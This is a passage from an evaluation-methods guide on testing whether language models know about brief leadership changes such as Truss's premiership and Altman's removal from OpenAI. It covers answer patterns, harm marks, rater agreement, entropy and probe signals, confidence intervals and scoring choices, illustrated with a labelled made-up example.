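In an A-B-C episode, one correct name can be enough to identify a model that knows the whole story. For the Truss episode, we can keep the same starting probabilities and assume that a model answers "Sunak" for 1 November 2022 with probability 0.98 if it knows the whole story and 0.05 otherwise. A correct answer then raises the probability that the model knows the whole story from 0.60 to 0.97.

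### Reading the six answers together

The tester has six answers for each episode and can learn more from their pattern than from any one answer. Each state of knowledge should produce the following answers for the Truss episode, where "later" means Sunak or one of his successors.

| The model has learned | 1. Now | 2. 1 June 2022 | 3. 1 October 2022 | 4. 1 November 2022 | 5. Left in October? | 6. Everyone in 2022 |
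|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole episode | Later | Johnson | Truss | Sunak | yes | Johnson, Truss, Sunak |
| nothing of it | Johnson | Johnson | Johnson | Johnson | no | Johnson |
| only the first handover | Truss | Johnson | Truss | Truss | no | Johnson, Truss |
| the names but not the dates | Later | Johnson | varies | varies | varies | Johnson, Truss, Sunak |
| everything, but it prefers the old name by default | Johnson | Johnson | Truss | Sunak | yes | Johnson, Truss, Sunak |

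For OpenAI, question 3 covers both 18 and 20 November 2023.

| The model has learned | 1. Now | 2. 1 October 2023 | 3. 18 and 20 November | 4. 1 December 2023 | 5. Left in November? | 6. Everyone in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole episode | Altman | Altman | Murati, Shear | Altman | yes | Altman, Murati, Shear, Altman |
| nothing of it | Altman | Altman | Altman, Altman | Altman | no | Altman |
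| only the departure | Murati | Altman | Murati, Murati | Murati | yes | Altman, Murati |
| the removal and return, but no stand-ins | Altman | Altman | varies | Altman | yes | Altman |

Real models will rarely match a row exactly, and some patterns fit more than one explanation. If a model names Altman every time but answers "yes" to question 5, it may have learned of the removal and return, or it may tend to answer "yes" to any question. The control question about October 2023 helps distinguish these two explanations.

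If a model names Truss as British prime minister on both 1 October and 1 November 2022, its answers don't show whether its training text stopped between those dates. A control question about a slightly later event, such as who won the World Cup that December, helps because a model that names Argentina has text from after Truss left.

The hardest pattern to interpret is when the model gives the old name every time and answers "no" to question 5. It may have no information about the episode, or it may have some that none of the six questions brought out. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) studied this distinction with ordinary trivia in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. Changing the prompt then produced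 errors on 4–24% of the facts that a model knew.

An instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts that the model had known, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on facts it hadn't known. So a question that a model fails is worth asking again in other words. If the right name then appears fairly often, the model probably knew it already.

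That method may work less well for short episodes. Simhi and colleagues left out every fact that a model got right in only some of the six attempts, because those cases are harder to interpret. The name of a stand-in who held office for two days is quite likely to be one of them. The tester should then report how often the name appeared instead of classifying it as known or unknown.

### A separate mark for harm

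The labels describe what a model got wrong, but they are a poor guide to whether the reply could hurt anybody. The answer "Jeremy Hunt" for 1 November 2022 is invented but does him no damage, while a correct reply about Altman can include a made-up accusation. Each reply therefore needs a second mark for potential harm, and a four-point scale is probably enough.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
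| 0 | nothing damaging to anyone named | "Boris Johnson" for 1 November 2022 |
| 1 | wrongly says that a person has lost a post or held one only briefly | Sébastien Lecornu as a former prime minister with a record short term |
| 2 | repeats a dismissal or accusation but leaves out how it ended | Altman removed for a lack of candour, with no mention of his return |
| 3 | invents a discreditable reason or act | a crime given as the reason for Altman's removal |

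Every sentence in the example for mark 2 is true, but the example misleads by leaving things out, so the tester has to decide how much of the aftermath a reply must include. Altman's return seems the minimum. An outside law firm's review also found in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, but it would be harsh to demand that finding in a two-sentence answer.

A reply that names several people should get the highest mark that applies to any of them. The labeller should give this mark without looking at the label from step 4, because people who know that a reply is "invented" may well judge it more severely.

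### Checking that two people agree

Two people should independently label a sample of perhaps 200 replies without knowing which model wrote each one. In a similar task, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) classified 295 answers about officially corrected documents as matching the erroneous version, the corrected version or neither. As a further safeguard, the judge didn't know which answer came from which version, and agreed with a second judgment in 58 of 60 cases. A tester can add a similar safeguard by giving labellers a list of names without dates.

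The share of replies on which two people agree is easy to understand, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, two annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.808. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, which is how often the annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Two categories of roughly equal size would produce that rate.

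Labels from a test of office holders may be much more lopsided, and kappa can then be low even when raters agree on most answers. In *CLEV* (2025), a study of language models as judges, human raters had lower kappa scores on questions about current facts, even though they agreed on at least 98% of the answers from two of the models. *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, attributes one of its low kappa scores to nearly everybody choosing "yes" rather than to real disagreement among the annotators.

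That conclusion doesn't always follow. In a made-up example, two people sort 200 replies into correct and not correct. They agree that 187 are correct and that 3 are not, and they disagree on the other 10. Observed agreement is 95%, chance agreement is 92.3%, and kappa is only 0.35. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian hallucination benchmark, uses Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that lopsided labels distort less. For these 200 replies, AC1 is about 0.95.

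But the two people agreed on only 3 of the 13 replies that at least one of them marked as not correct. If the test is meant to study wrong answers, the low kappa matters more than the raw agreement. The tester should publish the raw agreement and the full table of who gave which label, and include extra replies that the program labelled partial or invented, so there are enough to compare. If the two people repeatedly disagree about the same sort of reply, the written rule is probably unclear. The tester should then rewrite it and have both people label a fresh sample, because they will remember their arguments about the old one.

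## Whether confidence scores or internal signals can sort the wrong answers

Sorting answers by hand or by program requires a timeline, so it works only for offices that somebody has already researched. A signal from the model itself might work for any office. It might also help interpret the reply "Altman" for December 2023, which a model can give with or without any knowledge of his removal. Researchers have tried using the model's confidence and the numbers it computes internally while processing a question, but nobody seems to have tried either on short episodes.

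### Entropy, probes and AUROC

A language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ p log p

A model that gives "Johnson" 90% and "Truss" 10% has an entropy of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). An even split between the two gives 0.69, and an even spread over ten names gives 2.30. A model can phrase one answer in many ways, which raises the entropy even when every phrasing gives the same name. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe the usual remedy, semantic entropy. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures the entropy over the groups.

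A linear probe computes a score from the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The tester finds the weights from labelled examples, such as questions whose answers have changed since the model's cutoff and questions whose answers haven't. This doesn't change the model, but the tester needs access to its internal numbers, which in practice means an open model.

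AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. If the tester picks one changed and one unchanged fact at random, the AUROC is the probability that the changed one has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### A probe for facts that changed after the cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues' study, also titled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), used 3,511 questions from Wikidata timelines and six small open models. For each model, they labelled every question by whether its answer had changed after that model's cutoff. They put all questions about the same fact into either the training set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't classify test questions just by matching them to an office in the training set.

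A probe could still do well using only the year, because an answer for 2025 is more likely to have changed than one for 2015. The main results therefore cover only questions about years after the cutoff.

| Model | Probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
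| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, while the probe averaged 0.89. The abstract gives a slightly lower range for the probe, 0.80 to 0.93. Part of the probe's lead comes from choosing the best layer for each model. Another classifier, trained on the same labels without that choice, averaged 0.82 and scored only 0.63 on Qwen.

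A model could contain signs of an event that happened after its training text ended. Llama 2's text stops in September 2022, so it can't include Josh Shapiro taking office as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. But it can include the campaign to succeed Tom Wolf, who had reached his term limit, and the fact that football clubs often replace their coaches. The probe is presumably picking up patterns like these, so its output would be a forecast of change.

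If so, it should do badly on most short episodes that begin after the cutoff. Hardly anything written before 17 November 2023 suggested that OpenAI's board was about to remove Altman, and nothing suggested that he would be back within a week.

One way to check this explanation would be to train a classifier on the words of the questions alone. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this for a different problem, predicting when a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts, and its probe beat the text classifier by 0.11. However, entropy fitted to the labels scored 0.727, only 0.033 below the probe and within the margin of error. Comparing a trained probe with untrained entropy can therefore exaggerate the probe's advantage. This effect probably doesn't explain most of the gap here, since even an ensemble of confidence scores averaged only 0.53 in the study by Elbadry and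 colleagues.

### Identical questions, different cutoffs

To show that the probe depends on what each model has learned, Elbadry and colleagues took handovers that fell between two models' cutoffs. They gave both models the same question and scored each model with its own probe. For a handover in early 2023, the answer had changed since Llama 2's cutoff but not since Qwen 2.5's, so Llama 2 should get the higher score.

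In the seven main pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff nearly always scored higher, with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998. The probability was 0.992 on 128 questions even for Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart. The researchers conclude that this rules out every explanation based on the question, such as the type of office or the year, because both models were given the same question.

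That conclusion is too strong, because each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff. For questions about 2023, Llama 2's probe had seen many examples labelled "changed", while Qwen's had seen examples labelled "unchanged". Two classifiers trained on those two sets of labels would also disagree, even if they saw only the words of the questions.

A second problem is that the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 700 questions, but the comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen used 985. Many of the 985 must therefore have been used, along with their "right" scores, to train at least one of the probes.

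A signal specific to each model is still plausible. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that after instruction training, both of their measures of the year a model treats as current came within a year of its cutoff, so the model represents roughly when its training text ends. The cross-cutoff test would be much more convincing if it used only held-out facts and included a text classifier for comparison.

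### Do stale and invented answers look alike?

A second probe separated stale answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89–0.99. That is close to what a tester wants, but "stale" here means stale recall, in which the model names someone who had left office before its cutoff. Some of the figures must also rest on very few answers, because Qwen gave only 18 of this kind, compared with 190 from Llama 2, and a fifth of 18 is about four.

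Elbadry and colleagues argue that a probe is necessary because stale and invented answers look the same from outside. As evidence, they report that each layer's contribution to the chosen word followed a very similar pattern for both errors, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.997, and that the same layer contributed most. They also say that models repeat the same outdated name across samples, so it passes a consistency check.

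But their own entropy figures show that stale answers were on average much less certain than correct ones, and invented answers were less certain still. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for invented ones. In natural-logarithm units, these are equivalent to an even choice among about 3, 7 and 19 options.

The entropy values overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. When the researchers set a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale answers passed as confident, from 37% on Llama 3.1 to 72% on Qwen. That would be a poor safety check, though somewhat better than flagging a fifth of answers at random, which would miss about 80% of the stale ones.

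31% of the stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer. If entropy carried no information, this figure would be about 50%, because half of the correct answers are more confident than their own median. If the 80th percentile in the earlier result refers to correct answers, the two results together imply an AUROC of about 0.64 for separating stale from correct answers.

For comparison, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.65–0.88 for semantic entropy on ordinary hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. Entropy therefore seems to help a little in catching stale answers.

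Entropy varied with the type of answer, but it was near chance in the main results because those results separate changed facts from unchanged facts, and small models get many unchanged facts wrong too. The six models gave wrong answers about unchanged facts, other than naming past holders, on 46% to 76% of all 3,511 questions. Many of those answers were probably uncertain guesses, so high entropy was common in both groups and couldn't separate them.

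A model whose training text ends in early October 2022 might confidently name Truss as prime minister for November, because all the newest articles do. Or it might waver, because years of older text name Johnson. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis that favours wavering. It comes from DynamicQA, an earlier benchmark whose developers expected competing stored answers to raise semantic entropy.

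That benchmark is a poor guide to office holders, however. It uses the number of Wikipedia edits to estimate how changeable a fact is, so it can count a film's director as a changing fact. Dey and colleagues point out that such apparent changes often come from editors clarifying which film they mean.

### A detector for models that hold both names

Hossain and colleagues tried to detect parametric temporal conflict, in which a model has stored the newer name but is more likely to give the old one. The linear probe they trained on the same kind of internal signals could barely detect it.

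| Model | AUROC in the first version | AUROC after removing leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the first version, questions about the same country, company or club could appear in both the training and the test data. The team had also adjusted the probe's scores on the evaluation data. In the corrected version, they put each country, company or club in only one part of the data and merged those with identical names.

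Even 0.66 is of little practical use when conflicts are rare. At the main threshold, Mistral's detector flagged 146 test questions, of which only 16 were real conflicts, and it missed another 55. Heads of state and chief executives are among the offices that matter most to a tester interested in short-lived leaders, but they had the highest false alarm rates, at 29% and 26% of the questions without a conflict, compared with 6–13% for the other three offices.

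This failure need not contradict the better results of Elbadry and colleagues, because the two probes have different targets. Llama 3.1, for example, has a cutoff of December 2023. If an office changed hands in 2021, the model's training text may well include both names, so Hossain and colleagues could label the question a conflict, while Elbadry and colleagues would label the fact unchanged since the cutoff. If the office changed hands in 2025, Elbadry and colleagues would label the fact changed, but Hossain and colleagues would not label the question a conflict, because the model never learned the newer name.

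A Wikidata timeline and a cutoff date are enough to label whether a fact has changed since training, and the type of office gives some indication of this in advance. Whether a model prefers an old name depends on details of its training that the question may not reveal. Even the two Qwen models, which had the same training data, showed conflict on mostly different offices. Conflict is therefore probably harder to predict, however good the probe is.

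A tester would need both kinds of detector for partial answers. A model might name Truss for November 2022 because its training text ended in October, or because it learned too weakly that Sunak had replaced her. Only the first case resembles the problem on which a probe has worked.

### When a reversed change counts as no change

In their main text, Elbadry and colleagues call a fact changed if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the current holder. Their data contains no chief executives, but we can apply the definition to someone asking in December 2023 who leads OpenAI.

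| Training text ends | Leader at that time | Leader in December 2023 | Status of the fact | What the text covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Altman | Altman | unchanged | none of the episode |
| 18 November 2023 | Murati | Altman | changed | only the removal |
| 30 November 2023 | Altman | Altman | unchanged | the whole episode |

The first and last rows have the same status, so a probe trained on these labels would learn to treat them alike. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether a user needs a fresh answer, but the probe would be useless for telling the two models apart.

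The appendix instead counts a fact as changed if the correct holder's term began after the cutoff. By that rule, Altman's return in late November would make the fact count as changed for the model in the first row. But if the program also applies its rule for returning leaders to the correct holder, it uses Altman's first term, and the fact counts as unchanged.

A tester could use a simpler rule and label a question "changed" if any handover took place between the cutoff and the date asked about. This would correct the label, but a model whose training text ends in October 2023 still contains no information about the removal for a probe to find.

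One result is slightly more hopeful for models trained on text from after the episode. Elbadry and colleagues took the average difference between a model's internal numbers for stale and correct answers about heads of government, and added a large multiple of it to those numbers while the model processed a question. This made the outdated name less likely and the current name more likely in the five models they tested, though the current name's increase was tiny in Llama 2. Removing the difference changed none of Llama 2's 300 answers.

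They conclude that this direction represents competition between holders' names, not staleness itself. If they are right, a model that has learned about Murati and Shear might show more competition when it answers "Altman" than a model without that information. Someone could test this by comparing models with training cutoffs before and after November 2023, using Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a control.

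Training a new probe would be difficult with only a few dozen episodes. Hossain and colleagues trained each detector on 123 to 399 examples of conflict and still got results near chance. Asking the follow-up question about Altman's return is much easier, and it also works on closed models.

### Larger models and newer work

Elbadry and colleagues say it remains open whether their finding holds for the largest models. Some probes do work on larger models. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe to flag unsupported names, dates and citations in long replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The probe scored 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, and allowing small changes to the model raised the score to 0.90.

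But their labels don't distinguish stale answers from invented ones. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers treated the last two as hallucinations. "Boris Johnson" and "Jeremy Hunt" for November 2022 would both normally be marked as not supported. The labels were also noisy. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names and details.

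A probe that works on lasting changes could easily fail on short-lived ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for true and false statements on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The probes all scored above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train them. But a probe trained on one unusual form of lying scored only about 0.28, well below chance, on more basic types of true and false statement. Training on all the types together gave good results on every type, so the training data for a probe meant to work on short-lived changes should probably include examples of them.

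*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes could fail even when the subject changed only slightly, from one set of medical exam questions to another, although changing the style of the language did little harm.

Recent studies of confidence often leave out questions about office holders. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used a language model to remove questions whose reference answers might be out of date. The examples in the model's instructions included "who is the prime minister of japan" and "who is the ceo of apple". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) covers a newer closed model, Claude Sonnet 5, but excludes claims whose truth changes over time. These exclusions are sensible for studying confidence in general, but because of them, good results in these studies don't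 carry over to questions about leaders.

A tester can still measure how much a closed model's answers vary over repeated attempts. If a model answers "Truss" for 1 November 2022 in all ten attempts, the entropy over names is 0. If it answers "Truss" six times and "Sunak" four times, the entropy is 0.67 nats, and the model has evidently produced Sunak's name without a hint. A model with an entropy of 0 may still have learned that Sunak succeeded Truss.

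## Turning labels into scores, with a worked example

The following test is made up, but the published studies mentioned alongside it are real. A tester has questioned one model about 20 reversed changes, 20 brief successions and 40 controls, which are ordinary successions where the new leader stayed. Six questions per case and five samples per question give 2,400 replies, each labelled correct, stale, partial, invented or declined.

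For each question, the tester uses the label that at least three of the five samples share. The main scores come from question 4, which asks who held the office on a date shortly after the change.

### How 90% becomes 55%

For the reversed changes, the model names the right leader in 18 of 20 cases, or 90%. The tester then checks the model's answers to the other five questions to see which facts about each episode it gets right.

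| The model knows of | Names the right leader | Names a stand-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the departure and the return | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| only the departure | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| neither | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The model correctly reports both the leader's departure and return in only 11 of the 20 episodes, or 55%. In four others, it gives the right name because it never learned that the leader had left. In three more, it reports the departure but not the return, yet still names the old leader, presumably because so much older text names that leader.

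A model whose training ended before any of the 20 episodes might well score 95%, so the tested model's 90% is no evidence that it has learned of even one return.

Even 55% may be slightly too high. The model wrongly said yes to 2 of the 40 controls, which asked whether the leader had left office in a month when there was no change. At that rate, the model might have just agreed with the question in about one of the 11 cases.

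### Brief successions compared with the controls

| Answer to question 4 | Brief successions (20) | Controls (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 (45%) | 30 (75%) |
| Stale | 3 (15%) | 6 (15%) |
| Partial | 6 (30%) | not possible |
| Invented | 1 (5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Declined | 1 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) |

The model missed the latest handover in 9 of 20 answers about brief successions (45%) and 6 of 40 about controls (15%). The stale rates are equal and don't show this difference, because a control has only one handover to miss, while a model that misses the latest handover in a brief succession can give either a stale or a partial answer. The invented rates rest on one answer each and are too uncertain to compare.

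### Why the tester counts episodes

The model gave 100 replies to question 4 about brief successions, and 30 of them were partial. The 100 replies amount to fewer than 100 independent observations, because a model that has missed Truss's resignation will probably answer "Truss" all five times, and the fifth reply adds very little to the first.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for how much repeated measurements inflate the variance:

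1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of replies per episode and ρ is the correlation between them. With five replies and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 4.2, so 100 replies are worth about 24 independent ones. With perfect correlation, they are worth 20.

Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on a reading test was three times as large when he accounted for many questions sharing the same passage.

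The tester should therefore base the interval on 20 episodes. For a share p of n episodes, the Wilson 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 6 partial answers in 20 episodes, this gives 0.332 ± 0.187, or about 15% to 52%. Treating the replies as 100 independent observations would give 22% to 40%, which is less than half as wide and greatly understates the uncertainty.

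The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for tests this small. For the one invented answer in 20, it gives an interval of −5% to 15%, while Wilson gives 1% to 24%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

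Some methods keep all the replies and correct for the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recomputes the score. This is the right approach for large tests, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Corrected standard errors have a similar problem, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 20 episodes, it is safer to use one label per episode and a Wilson interval. Even then, two episodes from the same crisis, such as Lecornu's resignation and Le Maire's few hours as minister, are not fully independent.

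The majority label hides how often the model's answers varied. Miller describes a similar distortion when testers set the temperature to zero. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to 1 across a set of true/false questions. Its average score is 67%, but it scores 75% if it always gives its likelier answer. The tester should publish the average share of each label next to the majority counts.

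### More samples or more episodes?

Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking K samples per question reduces the variance of the score to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one sample. Five samples reduce it to 47% and ten to 40%, but more samples can't reduce it below 33%. Doubling the number of episodes halves the variance.

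Whether extra samples are enough depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough samples, a tester could measure the model's accuracy on these 20 episodes almost exactly. The interval of 15% to 52% is for accuracy on short episodes in general, and it assumes that the tester drew the 20 fairly.

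### What difference between two models could the test detect?

Suppose a second model gives the whole story for 15 of the 20 reversed changes, compared with 11 for the first. Both models answered the same questions, so the tester can compare them episode by episode. This usually gives a more precise result, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

With one right-or-wrong result per episode, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the episodes where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the second model is right in all five such episodes, the exact p-value is 0.06, and if there are six and it is right in all of them, the p-value is 0.03. So the smallest difference that could be significant is 6 of 20 episodes, or 30 percentage points, and only if the first model is never right where the second is wrong. A result of 15 correct against 11 is not significant because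 the difference is only four episodes.

A comparison has an 80% chance of giving a significant result if the true difference between the models is about 37 points and the weaker model never beats the stronger one. If each model sometimes wins, the difference must be larger.

Average scores over the five samples are somewhat more sensitive. Miller gives the smallest difference that a test can detect 80% of the time as

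δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n),

where ω² is the variance of the true difference from episode to episode, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between one model's samples. With his illustrative values (ω² = 1/9 and both σ² = 1/6), 20 episodes and five samples give 26 points. That is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes a large test. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 140 episodes.

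*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that with three of five common sample-size calculators, a user who adjusts the result for pairing in the obvious way gets half the number of questions needed.

A test of this size can therefore detect large failures but can't rank models with similar scores. Comparing ten models with each other also takes 45 comparisons, so about two pairs could look different at the 5% level by chance. The tester should correct for the number of comparisons.

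The comparison between brief successions and controls has similar limits. The 30-point difference between 45% and 15% has a 95% interval of about 6 to 52 points (by Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals). The model probably has more trouble with brief successions, but the test doesn't show how much more.

### Which cases belong in the denominator?

Two models can have the same number of correct answers and very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both got 38.8% right on its main check. Llama answered 30.0% of the questions wrongly and declined most of the rest, while Gemma answered 58.7% wrongly.

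Those error rates are shares of all questions. *FactNet* (2026), another test, divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model answered. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divides them by the number of questions the model did not get right. All three tests call the result a hallucination rate. Here are the *KGHaluBench* results with each denominator.

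| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 59% |
| questions answered | 44% | 60% |
| questions not answered correctly | 49% | 96% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly is the best headline figure for office holders, since it reflects how often a user would get a wrong name. The share of answered questions that are wrong estimates how far to trust a name the model gives. The third figure describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, and it can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong.

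A tester can also leave out episodes after the model's effective cutoff. In the made-up test, 4 of the 20 brief successions and 8 of the 40 controls came after it.

| Answer to question 4 | Brief, before cutoff (16) | Brief, after cutoff (4) | Controls, before cutoff (32) | Controls, after cutoff (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Stale | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Partial | 6 | 0 | not possible | not possible |
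| Invented | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Declined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three stale answers about brief successions were about episodes after the cutoff, so old training text is enough to explain them. The partial answers were all about earlier episodes. Among episodes before the cutoff, the model missed the latest handover in 6 of 16 brief successions (38%) but only 1 of 32 controls (3%), so the cutoff doesn't explain why brief successions are harder.

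This works only if the tester estimates the cutoff from separate questions, such as ones about other news. If the tester instead set the cutoff at the point where the model starts getting leaders wrong, they would exclude its failures by definition.

Jackson and colleagues keep recent questions in their score because they think it reasonable to reward newer knowledge. That suits someone choosing a product, but the earlier episodes are more useful for finding out why a model is wrong.

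### Credit for declining and for dated answers

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their alternative is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Declining earns 0. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it's 9. (They give 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

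*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but it doesn't tell the models about the penalty. Hiding the penalty tests how cautious a product is as sold. Stating it seems fairer for comparing what models know, because a model can't adapt to a rule it hasn't been given.

Any such penalty can rank a model that never answers above one that is often right. In the made-up test, the model got 9 brief successions right and 10 wrong, so it averages −0.05 per episode with a penalty of 1 and −1.55 with a penalty of 4. A model that declined all 20 would score higher, with an average of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out the same problem in their own index, where a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of 36.

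At the other extreme, *Composition Collapse* (2026) marks a declined answer as wrong if the fact falls within the model's training cutoff. That is reasonable for measuring how many facts a model can produce, but it brings back the reward for guessing.

It's better to report declined answers separately and check which ones were needless. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts declining against a model only on questions it can otherwise answer. Here, the model declined question 4 for one brief succession and three controls. When told to give its best guess, it named the right leader in one of the four, the control from before the cutoff. That refusal was needless, and the other three were appropriate.

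Openly dated answers also need a separate count. *HalluScore* (2026) treats a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presents it confidently and as an ordinary error if the model expresses doubt. "As of June 2022, Boris Johnson" falls between the two. If two of the three stale answers carried such a date, the tester can report "3 stale, 2 of them openly dated", so that readers can decide whether the date would have been enough of a warning.

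### What one combined score would hide

The average score over both patterns is 50% when a reversed change counts only if the model's answers show both the change and its reversal. Counting every right name raises the average to 27 of 40, or 68%, which is close to the controls' 75% and would make short episodes seem only slightly harder than ordinary successions.

More elaborate scores lose other information. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over answered ones in an F-score:

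F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + a),

where c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined answers. The made-up model scores 18 ÷ 39, or 0.46, on brief successions. If all six partial answers had been stale, the score would be the same.

A score with partial credit can be even worse. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) awards half a point for an answer that is right but imprecise, such as the correct genus without the species. "Truss" for 1 November 2022 is precise but false, so it shouldn't earn the half point.

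This also happens with current models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the *AA-Omniscience* questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The two changes cancelled out, so the models' net scores were level.

That second figure rose nine points, while wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The rises differ because the newer model got more questions right, which shrank the second figure's denominator.

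Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components of its broader Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index still adds them together, but readers can look up each one.

### From results to causes and remedies

The separate rates are useful because different errors need different fixes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for models that their users can't retrain. Search can supply information about an unfamiliar event, while having the model reread a passage can help if it ignored the passage's date. The table applies this distinction to the made-up results and to two follow-up checks.

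| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed change: right name, no sign of the episode | The training text has little or nothing about it | Search, or newer training text | The model knows of it, but the questions didn't bring it out |
| Reversed change: right name, only the departure | The model learned the return weakly or not at all | Text that reports the ending | The replies were too short to mention the return |
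| Stale answers, all after the effective cutoff | Old training text | Search, or newer training text | The estimated cutoff is too early, and the old name outweighs a newer one |
| Partial answers before the cutoff | The model learned the second handover weakly | Text that names all three leaders in order | The model knows all three names but confuses the dates |
| Invented answer | Guessing | Scoring and training that reward declining | The timeline is missing a stand-in |
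| Old name without a date, right name with one | The model holds both names and prefers the old one | A date next to the question | Any added phrase would have changed the answer |
| Declines, but gives the right name when told to guess | Training to be cautious about recent events | A stated confidence target | A lucky guess |

The tester can often check the alternative easily. For the six partial answers, the tester can use question 6, which asks for everyone who held the office that year. If the model lists all three leaders in order in four of the six cases, it has learned about those four second handovers, and text about the endings may be less useful than text with clear dates.

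A developer who then adds training text about these 20 episodes will probably raise the score on them, whether or not the model gets better at short episodes in general. To check for general improvement, the tester needs to repeat the test with episodes the developer hasn't seen.

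## Testing assistants that search the web

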